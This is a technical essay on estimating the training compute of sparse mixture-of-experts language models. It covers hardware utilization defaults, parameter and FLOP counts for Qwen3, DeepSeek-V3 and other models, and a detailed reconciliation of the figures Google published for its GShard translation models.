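NVIDIA ran these benchmarks under favourable conditions. Its engineers tuned each setup and forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens, which removes the slowdown from uneven load. The benchmarks also exclude the interruptions of a long run. They include no dense model, so we can't tell from them how much of the lost speed on GB200s is due to sparsity.

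The speeds are also somewhat higher than the 6ND rule would give. On H100s, DeepSeek-V3 processed 1,412 tokens per second per GPU. Six operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters makes

6 × 37 billion × 1,412 ≈ 313 trillion FLOP/s

or 32% of the 16-bit peak, where NVIDIA's own speed gives 37%. NVIDIA's count probably includes work that the rule omits, such as comparing tokens with one another. An outsider who wants an estimate comparable with 6ND should use the lower percentage. For the FP8 run on GB200s, the same correction lowers 42% to 36%.

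Full training runs tend to achieve lower utilization than benchmarks. Beam was trained on B300s, which belong to the same Blackwell generation as the GB200. Reflection AI reports utilization of 18 to 21% for Beam's main training stage and 13.7% for midtraining, a later stage that extended the model to handle much longer texts. These percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak.

Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA examined 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s in 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs and had an average MFU of 25.1%. In a separate review of several large clusters, the average was about 20%, below the 35 to 50% the reviewers considered healthy.

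Some of the highest figures were wrong. One sparse model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 288 GPUs, had a reported MFU of 54%. Its design shrinks each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the training software calculated the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. This inflated the operation count about threefold, and the corrected MFU was 18%. Counters on the chips, which also count recomputed work and padding, showed 26%. In another group of jobs, the software treated every layer as an ordinary dense layer, although the models mixed several kinds, and it reported 25% when the counters showed 16%. After the formula was corrected, similar runs reported about 18%, within a percentage point of the counters. A published MFU for an unusual sparse design is therefore worth checking against the number of tokens processed per second, if the developer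 gives it.

Utilization also depends on how sparse the model is. Sarkar and colleagues built a program that predicts utilization from the model's design and the cluster. They considered a training budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, to be completed in five days on four machines with eight B200 GPUs each. That is about a tenth of what the GPUs could do in that time at peak speed. Models with more than about 96% of their parameters inactive were predicted to miss the deadline, which means their utilization would be below about 10%. Beam and DeepSeek-V3, each with about 95% of their parameters inactive, achieve more than 10%, but they have different designs and use larger clusters. A very sparse model on a small cluster could fall well below the usual figures.

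Comparable figures for Google's recent TPUs are hard to find. The highest utilization that Epoch AI's guide gives for a named Google model is 56.5%, for LaMDA, a dense chatbot model that Google described in 2022. This figure shows what utilization Google's software could reach with a dense model at the time, but it is weak evidence about sparse models on today's TPUs.

### The effect of the number format

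DeepSeek-V3's 368 trillion FLOP/s on an H100 is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion and 19% of its FP8 peak of 1,978 trillion. Using either percentage with its own peak gives the same compute estimate, but using the 37% with the FP8 peak would double it.

Many runs use more than one format. For these, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak, the speed the chip would reach if each operation ran at the peak for its own format:

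effective peak = total operations ÷ (BF16 operations ÷ BF16 peak + FP8 operations ÷ FP8 peak)

If half the operations on an H100 are in BF16 and half in FP8, the effective peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, and 368 trillion is 28% of it. Pedersen and colleagues saw the choice of formats affect MFU in a sparse model that trained on 6,144 GB200s. While looking for faults, the developers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to BF16 alone. The speed stayed roughly the same, but the MFU rose because the effective peak fell.

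FP8 also speeds up training by much less than it raises peak speed. On GB200s, DeepSeek-V3 ran only 22% faster in FP8 than in BF16, and Qwen3-235B 23% faster. An outsider who doesn't know the number format can therefore use the 16-bit peak and a utilization measured against it. If the run used FP8, the estimate will be perhaps 20% too low. Guessing that it used FP8 and applying a typical BF16 utilization to the FP8 peak could make the estimate about 60% too high.

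### A default for sparse runs

For a sparse language model whose utilization is unreported, a reasonable default is 25% of the 16-bit peak, with a range of 15 to 40%. These figures are for MFU averaged over all reported chip time, so they already allow for interruptions. The range is a judgement based on a handful of cases. NVIDIA's tuned benchmarks support the top of the range, at 30 to 42% by the company's own count and somewhat less by 6ND. Beam and the corrected NVIDIA jobs are near the bottom, at about 18%, and Beam's midtraining was lower still.

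For a sparse model from an experienced developer, the lower part of Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50% is a reasonable assumption, especially if the hardware keeps data exchange between experts on fast links. Utilization of 15 to 20% is more likely for a first large run, a very sparse design, or training on long texts. Assuming 40% for a run that achieved 20% would double the compute estimate, but the same error could occur with a poorly optimized dense run.

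For a sparse model that took a million H100-hours to train, the default gives 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a range of 5.3 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴. The range extends a factor of about 1.6 either way, well within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" estimates. Counting all the operations the chips performed, including recomputation, would raise the estimate by as much as a third.

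## Counting parameters and operations in a sparse model

An operation count, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, needs no guess about utilization. Take Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives about 36 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

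Using all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10²⁵, more than ten times too much.

The short rule is good enough for many purposes, but it wrongly assumes that every active parameter requires the same amount of computation, and it leaves out the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. Counting the operations in each layer shows how much this matters.

### A layer-by-layer count

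Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers, each with 128 experts, and every token uses eight experts per layer. Tokens pass between layers as vectors of 4,096 numbers (the model's width). Each expert has an inner width of 1,536 and consists of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 4,096 numbers into 1,536, the program combines the two results by multiplication, and the third matrix turns the product back into 4,096 numbers. The expert parameters are therefore

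- 3 × 4,096 × 1,536 ≈ 18.9 million per expert
- 18.9 million × 128 × 94 ≈ 227.1 billion in total
- 18.9 million × 8 × 94 ≈ 14.2 billion active

In attention, each token produces queries, keys and values, which are short vectors of 128 numbers here. An attention head compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, then uses the results to mix those tokens' values. Qwen3 has 64 query heads but only four sets of keys and values, each serving 16 query heads. The queries take up 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, the keys 512 and the values 512. A fourth matrix turns the heads' combined output of 8,192 numbers back into 4,096. Each layer's attention has

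4,096 × (8,192 + 512 + 512 + 8,192) ≈ 71.3 million parameters

or 6.7 billion over 94 layers, and every token uses all of them.

The remaining components are small. Each router has 4,096 × 128 parameters, about half a million. The input embedding is a table that supplies a vector for each token, and the output layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Each has 151,936 × 4,096 parameters, or 0.62 billion.

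| Part | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training FLOP per token (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 227.10 | 14.19 | 85.2 |
| Attention matrices | 6.70 | 6.70 | 40.2 |
| Routers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Input embedding | 0.62 | 0.62 | almost 0 |
| Output layer | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| Sum, before rounding | 235.09 | 22.19 | 129.4 |

The total agrees with the 235.09 billion parameters listed in Keras' software documentation, on the page *Qwen3MoeBackbone model*. This check is useful because published tables contain mistakes. *MoE-Inference-Bench* (2025) lists the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B with a width of 5,120 and an inner width of 13,824. With 128 experts in each of 48 layers, the experts alone would have 1.3 trillion parameters. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a width of 2,048 and an inner width of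 768, which do give a total of 30.5 billion.

### What model names mean

Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total, fewer than the 56 billion (eight times 7 billion) that its name suggests, because only the feed-forward blocks exist in eight versions. These versions share the same attention and vocabulary matrices.

The dimensions in *MoE-Inference-Bench* give each expert 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 parameters per layer, or 5.6 billion over 32 layers. Eight experts have 45.1 billion, which leaves about 1.6 billion of the total for everything else. One expert per layer plus the shared parts comes to about 7 billion, which is presumably the 7B in the model's name. Two experts per layer plus the shared parts come to 12.9 billion. Using 7 billion in the rule would give little more than half the right answer, and using 56 billion would give more than four times the right answer.

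Other developers use different naming conventions. Alibaba puts the total first and marks the active parameters with an A. OLMoE-1B-7B has the active parameters first, with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion in total. The 64 in Switch-Base-64 is the number of experts.

### Parts that people count differently

**Input embedding.** Looking up a token's vector takes no multiplication, so Epoch AI counts it as zero FLOP. Leaving out the embedding table lowers Qwen3's active parameters by 2.8%, to 21.6 billion. The percentage is larger for small sparse models, which often have the same vocabulary as bigger models in their family. It is 9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Vocabularies have also grown. Hugging Face's model card for a newer Alibaba model, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, lists 248,320 tokens at a width of 4,096. That table has a billion parameters, equivalent to 6% of the model's 17 billion active ones. Some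 small models use a single matrix for both input and output, which must then be counted.

The **output layer** is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so a full count should include it. In Qwen3 it accounts for 3% of the arithmetic in the table above. Many scaling studies leave it out, which can matter in small experiments. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) mentions three models with 1.7 billion parameters and vocabularies of 250,000 or more, in which the output layer has roughly 30% of the parameters.

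**Router.** It accounts for 0.2% of Qwen3's arithmetic, so it makes no practical difference whether one counts it.

**Shared experts.** Many sparse models have shared experts, which process every token in addition to the experts the router picks. Qwen3 has none. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each of its 58 sparse layers. Using the dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), each has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44 million parameters. Together they account for 2.6 billion, or 7%, of the model's 37 billion active parameters. Leaving out shared experts would cause a much larger error for Qwen2-57B-A14B, an older Alibaba model. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists eight activated experts and notes that this number excludes another eight shared ones, so counting only the listed experts would miss half of the expert computation.

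**Dense layers.** The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 are dense, and *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) lists between one and five dense layers in most of the six recent sparse models it covers. DeepSeek-V3's dense blocks have an inner width of 18,432, exactly nine times that of an expert, and each token in a sparse layer uses nine experts (eight chosen and one shared). Counting the three dense layers as sparse would therefore leave the active parameter count unchanged but add 33 billion parameters to the total.

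**Dropped and padded tokens.** The rule assumes that every token reaches all its experts. If a run dropped 5% of Qwen3's expert assignments, the required arithmetic would fall by about 3%, because the experts account for a little under 60% of it, counting attention over the text. If each expert's input were padded to hold 25% more tokens than it needed on average, the chips would perform about 14% more operations in total, but the operations on padding don't belong in an operation count.

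**Extra prediction heads.** Some developers add a module during training that predicts tokens further ahead, and may discard it afterwards. This is probably why NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists it at 671 billion. The experts in one extra sparse layer would account for 11.3 billion of the difference, and copies of the vocabulary matrices could account for most of the rest. In a model like Qwen3, a module with one layer and a second pass through the output layer would add about 4% to the count. The parts in the table already add up to Qwen3's published total, so the released model has no such module.

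### The cost of longer texts

The work of comparing tokens, which 6ND omits, follows from the dimensions of the attention heads. To compare one query with one key, a head multiplies 128 pairs of numbers and adds the products, which takes 256 FLOP. Mixing in the corresponding value takes another 256. With 64 heads, each pair of tokens costs

64 × 512 = 32,768 FLOP per layer

Sharing keys and values among heads doesn't reduce this, because every query head still makes its own comparisons.

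A token can look only at itself and the tokens before it. In a text of 4,096 tokens it has about 2,048 to look at on average, so the forward pass costs 32,768 × 2,048 ≈ 67 million FLOP per layer. The backward pass costs twice as much again. Over 94 layers the total is

3 × 67 million × 94 ≈ 18.9 billion FLOP per token

In general, with attention width meaning the number of heads times the size of each head:

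context term = 6 × layers × attention width × text length

The term is proportional to text length, while the work in the earlier table stays the same. The table below gives the term as a share of that work for three Qwen3 models. The figures for the dense model assume that its heads also have 128 numbers.

| Text length in tokens | Qwen3-235B-A22B (sparse) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse) | Qwen3-32B (dense) |
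|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 15% | 26% | 7% |
| 8,192 | 29% | 53% | 13% |
| 16,384 | 58% | 106% | 27% |
| 32,768 | 117% | 212% | 54% |

For the largest model, the two kinds of work are equal at about 28,000 tokens. NVIDIA similarly says attention starts to dominate the computation somewhere between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The context term adds proportionally more compute in sparse models because a mixture of experts reduces arithmetic only in the feed-forward blocks. Qwen3-235B-A22B has the depth and attention of a large model, with 94 layers compared with 64 in the dense Qwen3-32B, but each token uses only 8 of its 128 experts. If every token used all 128, the context term at 4,096 tokens would still be 18.9 billion FLOP but would add only 1.3% to the other computation.

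Benchmark results confirm the count. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B*, a page of test records, reports 8,784 tokens per second and 1,300 trillion FLOP/s for each GB300 chip, on texts of 4,096 tokens. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 148.0 billion FLOP per token. Adding up the experts, attention matrices, output layer and context term gives

85.2 + 40.2 + 3.7 + 18.9 = 148.0 billion

The routers would bring it to 148.3 billion, so NVIDIA's software apparently leaves them out.

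We can now estimate the whole run. Alibaba trained the model on about 35 trillion tokens in texts of 4,096, followed by "hundreds of billions" of tokens in texts of up to 32,768. Assuming half a trillion for this last stage, the parts are:

- 36 trillion tokens × 129.4 billion ≈ 4.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the work that doesn't depend on text length
- 35.5 trillion × 18.9 billion ≈ 0.67 × 10²⁴ for attention over the shorter texts
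- 0.5 trillion × 151 billion ≈ 0.08 × 10²⁴ for attention over the longer ones

The total is 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14% more than the short rule gives. This is probably a little high. Developers usually join several short documents to fill 4,096 tokens, and if the software compares tokens only within the same document, it makes fewer comparisons. Without any context term, the total would be 4.7 × 10²⁴, so the short rule's 4.8 × 10²⁴ is at most about 12% too low.

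Some newer models reduce the context term by changing attention. According to vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running one of Alibaba's 2026 models, only 23 of the model's 92 layers compare all tokens. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and takes the same compute per token however long the text is. An analyst should count only the 23 layers in the formula above and add the compute for linear attention separately.

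### Why scaling studies use C = MD

Scaling studies train many models with the same compute budget, varying how much goes into a larger model and how much into more tokens. This works only if the budgets really are equal. Recent studies of sparse models therefore often replace 6ND with

C = MD

where M is the training FLOP per token, counted from the architecture, and D is the number of tokens. For Qwen3 at 4,096 tokens, M is about 148 billion, whereas six times the active parameters is 133 billion.

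The difference can be far larger in the small models on which researchers fit their formulas. *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The smallest had six layers, a width of 256 and 7 million active parameters, leaving out the vocabulary matrices as the paper does. Six times that parameter count is 42 million FLOP per token, but the paper's formula for M gives 117 million, 2.8 times as much, because most of the arithmetic is attention over texts of 4,096 tokens. Every token in these models can attend to the whole text, which doubles the context term. For the largest model in the same set of experiments, the ratio is only about 1.5. Researchers who fixed 6ND instead of MD would unknowingly have given the small models far more compute than the large ones.

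Dense models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists the parameter counts of two families of small dense models beside M, which appears to be training FLOP per token. M exceeds six times the parameter count by 21 to 25% in the smallest models and by 12% in the largest.

Designs with the same number of active parameters can also differ in M. Attention does more arithmetic per parameter than experts do, so moving parameters from experts to attention raises M. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, varied attention's share of the FLOP from 20 to 50% and found little effect on performance. Developers can therefore choose quite different balances, which can't be inferred from the number of active parameters alone.

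Papers define M differently, however. Tian and colleagues define it as the FLOP of a single forward pass, which would make MD a third of the training compute, but their appendix multiplies the forward pass by three. The appendix formula also omits one of attention's two large matrices, and counts two matrices for a shared expert but three for each of the others. Zhu and colleagues include the backward pass in M and leave out the output layer.

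Their formula also assumes that attention is as wide as the model. In Qwen3-235B-A22B it is twice as wide, and a configuration file on Hugging Face that matches the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B gives the same ratio. The unchanged formula would therefore count only half of the larger model's attention matrices. The context term would still be correct, because halving the attention width offsets the doubling that comes from assuming tokens attend in both directions. The resulting M would be 124 billion, 14% below the 145 billion that the same definition gives with the correct width. Anyone comparing values of M from different papers should recalculate them from the architectures.

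### Encoder-decoder models

Qwen3 sends every token through all its layers. Encoder-decoder models, common in translation, have one stack of layers (the encoder) for the input and another (the decoder) for the output, so 6ND overestimates their compute, as it did for Meena. The rule becomes

C ≈ 6 × (parameters used per input token × input tokens + parameters used per output token × output tokens)

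For example, *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) describes Switch-Base, an early sparse model from Google, as having 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, a width of 768 and experts with an inner width of 3,072. If each token uses one expert, each expert has two matrices, and the attention matrices are 768 × 768, then the encoder has 85 million active parameters, and the decoder with its output layer has 138 million. But 14 million of the decoder's parameters process input tokens, turning the encoder's results into keys and values. An input token therefore uses 99 million parameters, and an output token uses the other 124 million.

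For a task with 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the correct count is

6 × (99 million × 400 + 124 million × 100) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP

Multiplying all 223 million by all 500 tokens would give 6.7 × 10¹¹, more than twice as much.

Epoch AI works through a count for the original transformer, a dense translation model from 2017. It counts 25,000 tokens per training step as passing through both the encoder and the decoder, although each batch contained about 25,000 tokens in each language. This is right because input tokens pass only through the encoder and output tokens only through the decoder, so one of each makes a single pass through the whole network. Counting all 50,000 tokens as passing through both would double the answer.

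The same example wrongly gives each attention head an input of 64 numbers instead of the token's full vector of 1,024. Correcting this raises the forward pass from 310 million to 415 million FLOP per pair of tokens, and the training compute from 7.0 × 10¹⁸ to 9.3 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's parameter count still matched the published 213 million, but only because a second error cancelled the first. Epoch AI counted three matrices for the two embeddings and the output layer, which share one. A matching parameter total can therefore hide errors. The Qwen3 count above is better supported because it also matches NVIDIA's FLOP per token.

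### Models grown from dense ones

Some developers start a sparse model from a dense one they have already trained, a method known as upcycling. Alibaba made Qwen2-57B-A14B this way. Its engineers copied a dense model's feed-forward blocks, shuffled the parameters in each copy and cut the copies into small experts. They then reset half of each expert's parameters to random values, so that the experts would develop differently.

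The *Qwen2 Technical Report* gives 4.5 trillion training tokens for the sparse model. By the short rule, this stage took

6 × 14 billion × 4.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP

But the dense model had its own training run. If it was the Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 7 trillion tokens, that run took another 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would then be 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 80% higher than the count for the sparse stage alone. Epoch AI includes the compute of pretrained base models in its database. Chip-hours for the sparse stage would also leave out the dense run, so a hardware estimate and an operation count could agree and both be too low.

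Earlier models can also contribute through the training data. Alibaba used several Qwen2.5 models to extract text from documents and write synthetic text for Qwen3, producing trillions of tokens. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two FLOP per active parameter per token. If a dense model with 72 billion parameters had written a trillion of those tokens, it would have used at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3% of Qwen3-235B-A22B's training compute. Several Qwen3 models trained on the same data, so an analyst who includes this compute also has to decide how to divide it among them.

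## Checking the methods against each other: Google's GShard translation models

GShard is software that Google built in 2020 to spread a model's experts over thousands of TPU cores. The translation models Google trained with it are a good test of both estimating methods because Lepikhin and colleagues published the core-years and most of the inputs for an operation count. They also compared the sparse models with a dense one trained on the same data and the same type of chip. A hardware estimate that assumes 33% utilization is two to three times the operation count for the largest sparse model and 9 to 18 times the count for the dense model.

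### The experiment

Each GShard model was trained to translate from 100 languages into English. The training data contained about 13 billion examples from the web, with billions for some languages and only tens of thousands for others. Lepikhin and colleagues measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and averaged it over the languages.

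Google trained six sparse models with experts of the same size. The models differ in their number of layers and in the number of experts per sparse layer. In each model, half the layers are in the encoder and half in the decoder, and every other layer is sparse. The number of cores equals the number of experts per sparse layer, so each core holds one expert from each of those layers. All six models trained on a trillion tokens, and their loss was still falling at that point.

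The dense model has 96 layers and trained "to convergence", which took more than six weeks. The table also includes 100 dense models, one per language, which Lepikhin and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Model | Experts per sparse layer | Layers | Cores | Days | Core-years | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 600 billion | 2,048 | 36 | 2,048 | 4.0 | 22.4 | 44.3 |
| Sparse, 200 billion | 2,048 | 12 | 2,048 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 41.3 |
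| Sparse, 150 billion | 512 | 36 | 512 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| Sparse, 50 billion | 512 | 12 | 512 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 40.0 |
| Sparse, 37 billion | 128 | 36 | 128 | 17.3 | 6.1 | 39.0 |
| Sparse, 12.5 billion | 128 | 12 | 128 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| Dense, 2.3 billion | – | 96 | 2,048 | about 42 | about 235.5 | 36.9 |
| 100 dense models, 0.4 billion each | – | – | – | – | about 29 | 30.8 |

The largest sparse model beat the dense one by 7.4 points with less than a tenth of the core-years, and the smallest came within 0.2 points of it with less than a hundredth of the core-years. Adding experts improved the results, but with diminishing returns. Among the 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts added 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 added 1.3. The best model size also depended on how much hardware time was available. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Lepikhin and colleagues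 report that the 150-billion-parameter model had the lowest training loss after five core-years, and the 600-billion-parameter model had the lowest after 30.

### Counting the operations

Google did not publish an operation count for these models, so the counts below are calculated from the dimensions in the paper's appendix. Each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the feed-forward blocks and experts have an inner width of 8,192. Attention has 16 heads of 128 numbers each, for a total width of 2,048, twice the model's width. One attention block has 4 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 8.4 million parameters, and one expert has 2 × 1,024 × 8,192 ≈ 16.8 million.

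In an encoder-decoder model, one input token and one output token together make a single pass through the network. For the 36-layer models, such a pair uses:

- 302 million parameters for attention within each text, in 36 layers
- 151 million for attention from the decoder to the encoder, in 18 layers
- 302 million for the dense feed-forward blocks, in 18 layers
- 604 million for two experts in each of the 18 sparse layers
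- 33 million for the output layer, which has a vocabulary of 32,000

This gives 1.39 billion active parameters. Two figures published by Patterson and colleagues support this reading of the architecture. They list 619 billion parameters in total, which matches 618.5 billion for the experts (2,048 in each of 18 layers) plus the rest of the model. They also say that each token activates 0.25% of the model, or about 1.55 billion parameters, which is close to the 1.53 billion we get by adding the routers and input embedding tables to the 1.39 billion.

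The number of tokens is less certain. A footnote says that the trillion tokens are "source side", meaning text in the original language. If the English side has about as many, there are a trillion pairs, and the count is

6 × 1.39 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

If the trillion covers both sides, there are half a trillion pairs and the count is 4.2 × 10²¹. The 12-layer models have 0.49 billion active parameters, which gives 2.9 × 10²¹ if the trillion covers one side and 1.5 × 10²¹ if it covers both.

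Two simplifications in the count have little effect. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which would add about 1% for texts of 100 tokens. It also assumes that every token uses two experts, although the router sometimes skips the second expert at random, more often when that expert's weight is small. If the router always skipped the second expert, the count would fall by 22%.

### An impossible utilization

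The footnote supports the higher count, but the smaller clusters cast doubt on it. A TPU v3 core running at peak speed performs 1.94 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Dividing each count by the FLOP the cores could have performed at peak speed in the reported time gives the implied utilization, excluding any recomputation.

| Sparse model | Count if the tokens are on one side | Implied utilization | Implied utilization if the tokens are on both sides |
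|---|---|---|---|
| 600 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 19% | 10% |
| 200 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 20% | 10% |
| 150 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 28% | 14% |
| 50 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 31% | 15% |
| 37 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 71% | 35% |
| 12.5 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 79% | 40% |

The 71% for the 37-billion model is not credible. This model has 36 layers, so its chips probably repeated nearly the whole forward pass to save memory. Counting that work, they would have run at 94% of peak speed. But exchanging tokens between cores took 16% of layer time at this scale, and even the large matrix multiplications ran at little more than 85% of peak. The 79% for the 12-layer model is too high for the same reasons, even though that model didn't need to repeat any work. For comparison, *GSPMD* (2021), which describes Google's follow-up to GShard, reports 50 to 55% for models that combine sparse and dense layers on TPU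 v3 chips.

Counting tokens on both sides would halve every figure in the table, which would solve the problem. Alternatively, the two 128-expert models may have used smaller batches (the tokens processed in one training step) than the paper lists. The listed sizes are 4 million tokens for runs on 2,048 cores and 1 million for runs on 512 or 128 cores. That is about 2,000 tokens per core in four of the runs, but about 8,000 in the two with 128 experts.

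The step times don't fit 8,000 tokens per core for the 37-billion-parameter model, which has 128 experts. The 600-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 experts, took 1.39 seconds per step. Lepikhin and colleagues report that execution time rises 1.7 times from 128 to 2,048 experts when the tokens per core stay constant. With 128 experts, a step should therefore take about 0.8 seconds at 2,000 tokens per core, and about 3.3 seconds at 8,000 if time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The 37-billion-parameter model took 1.49 seconds, which suggests a batch of a little under half a million tokens. The same calculation for the 12-layer models gives a similar result.

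If those batches were half as large, the trillion tokens could still count only one side of the translation pairs. The 37-billion model would then have trained on about half a trillion tokens, at a utilization of about a third. Smaller batches would also help explain why the 128-expert models seemed to learn so slowly. The 37-billion model needed 321 billion tokens to reach a training loss that the 150-billion model reached after 66 billion. Lepikhin and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's limited capacity, but an overstated batch size would also make it appear to need more tokens.

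At least one published input is therefore wrong or means something other than it seems to. For the 600-billion-parameter model, both counts are still possible because 10% and 19% are both reasonable utilizations for an early sparse model on 2,048 cores. Training logs that gave the number of tokens on each side would settle the question.

The uncertainty also limits what we can conclude from the three 36-layer models. They have the same number of active parameters and reportedly trained on the same number of tokens, yet they took 6.1, 15.5 and 22.4 core-years. If we assumed the same utilization for all three, our compute estimates would differ by up to a factor of 3.7. Some of that difference could come from the doubtful batches. The estimates for the 512-expert and 2,048-expert models, whose batches aren't in doubt, would differ by a factor of 1.4.

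### Google's later measurement

Patterson and colleagues report 1.33 × 10²² operations for the 600-billion-parameter model, which is 1.6 times the higher count and 3.2 times the lower one. Their total includes every operation the chips performed, so it should be larger than either count.

The extra operations have three main sources:

1. **Recomputation.** Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total by a third.
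2. **Padding.** The chips also process the empty places at each expert. The formula in the main text gives two places per token, just enough for two experts. The appendix of the 2021 version gives more. It divides each batch into twice as many groups as there are cores, here 4,096 groups, and allows each group two places at every expert. If the 4 million tokens in a batch are all on one side, a group has about 1,000 tokens and 4,096 places, or about four per token. At least half the experts' arithmetic then goes into empty places, as much extra work as another 604 million active parameters. If the batch covers both sides, there are about eight places per token.
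3. **Routing.** The software moves tokens to the experts and back by matrix multiplication. With 4,096 places and vectors of 1,024 numbers, this costs as much as 151 million more parameters over 18 layers. The routers themselves add 38 million.

Together these account for the gap, but they don't show which token count is right.

| Tokens in the trillion | Places per token | Operations performed, with recomputation |
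|---|---|---|
| One side | 2 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| One side | 4 | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Both sides | 2 | 0.6 × 10²² |
| Both sides | 8 | 1.4 × 10²² |

Two of the four combinations come within 10% of the measured 1.33 × 10²², and they have different token counts. Only the third is clearly too low.

The training time is also uncertain. Patterson and colleagues give 3.1 days, while the original paper gives four. Four days fits the original paper's other figures, since 250,000 steps at 0.72 steps per second take 4.0 days. To finish in 3.1 days, training would have had to run about 30% faster or stop after about three-quarters of the tokens. If the chips kept up the measured speed for four days, they performed about 1.7 × 10²² operations, which would match the second row of the table instead.

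The corrected version of the 2021 forum estimate, which uses only the core-years and an assumed utilization of 33%, gives 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. This is close to Google's measured total, but 1.7 to 3.4 times the arithmetic the model required. A utilization of 25%, the default suggested above for sparse models, gives 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.3 to 2.6 times the required amount.

### The dense model

The paper gives less detail about the dense model. Its 96 layers are probably divided evenly between encoder and decoder. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a dense translation model with 24 layers in each half, a width of 1,024 and 1.3 billion parameters. Doubling its layers but not its vocabulary tables gives about 2.3 billion parameters, the published size of the 96-layer model.

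A footnote says that this model had processed more than a trillion tokens "at 300k steps", with about 4 million tokens per step. That is 1.2 trillion tokens, and the count is

6 × 2.3 billion × 1.2 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

or 0.8 × 10²² if the tokens are on both sides. In 235.5 core-years the cores could have performed 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the implied utilization is only 2 to 4%. Each step would have taken 12 seconds, almost nine times as long as a step of the 600-billion sparse model with the same number of tokens.

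The chips could run dense models much faster than that. Lepikhin and colleagues tested dense language models with 64 billion to a trillion parameters on 2,048 TPU v3 cores and measured a utilization of 47 to 48%. The six-operation rule gives a similar result. The 64-billion model processed 150,700 tokens per second, so

6 × 64 billion × 150,700 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

which is 46% of the cores' combined peak of 1.26 × 10¹⁷. These models are at least eight times as wide as the translation model, and large matrices are easier to process efficiently. But at 48%, the translation model would have finished its 300,000 steps in about three days, and it took six weeks.

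The training software is one possible cause. GPipe divides a model's layers into consecutive groups and places each group on a different accelerator. Without further measures, only one accelerator would be working at a time, because each has to wait for the previous group's output. GPipe therefore splits every batch into small parts and passes them along one after another, like items on an assembly line. With K accelerators and M parts, the idle share of the time is about

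(K − 1) ÷ (M + K − 1)

or 18% for 8 accelerators and 32 parts. Huang and colleagues found that the idle time was negligible in practice when M was at least four times K. When they increased the number of accelerators from two to eight, a 48-layer transformer ran 3.5 times as fast, close to the ideal four.

Even if Google had used GPipe badly, this probably wouldn't explain the whole shortfall. In the same tests, training on eight accelerators was 4.8 times slower when each batch was left whole than when it was split into 32 parts. That slowdown would reduce 48% to 10%, which is still above the 2 to 4% estimated here. GPipe also recomputes activations, but counting the extra forward pass only raises the estimate to between 2 and 5%.

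Alternatively, training may have continued well past 300,000 steps. The footnote may only record when the model passed a trillion tokens, to allow a quality comparison with the sparse models, while the 235.5 core-years cover the whole run to convergence. At a utilization of 20%, six weeks would allow 9 × 10²² FLOP, or between 1.7 million and 3.3 million steps. The published figures fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two. Longer training seems at least as likely as a utilization of 2 to 4% on hardware that Google was otherwise using much more efficiently.

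### Dividing the tenfold gap

If the dense model did stop at 300,000 steps, most of the difference in core-years comes from utilization.

| | Sparse, 600 billion | Dense, 2.3 billion | Dense relative to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-years | 22.4 | 235.5 | 10.5 times |
| Hardware estimate at 33% utilization | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²³ | 10.5 times |
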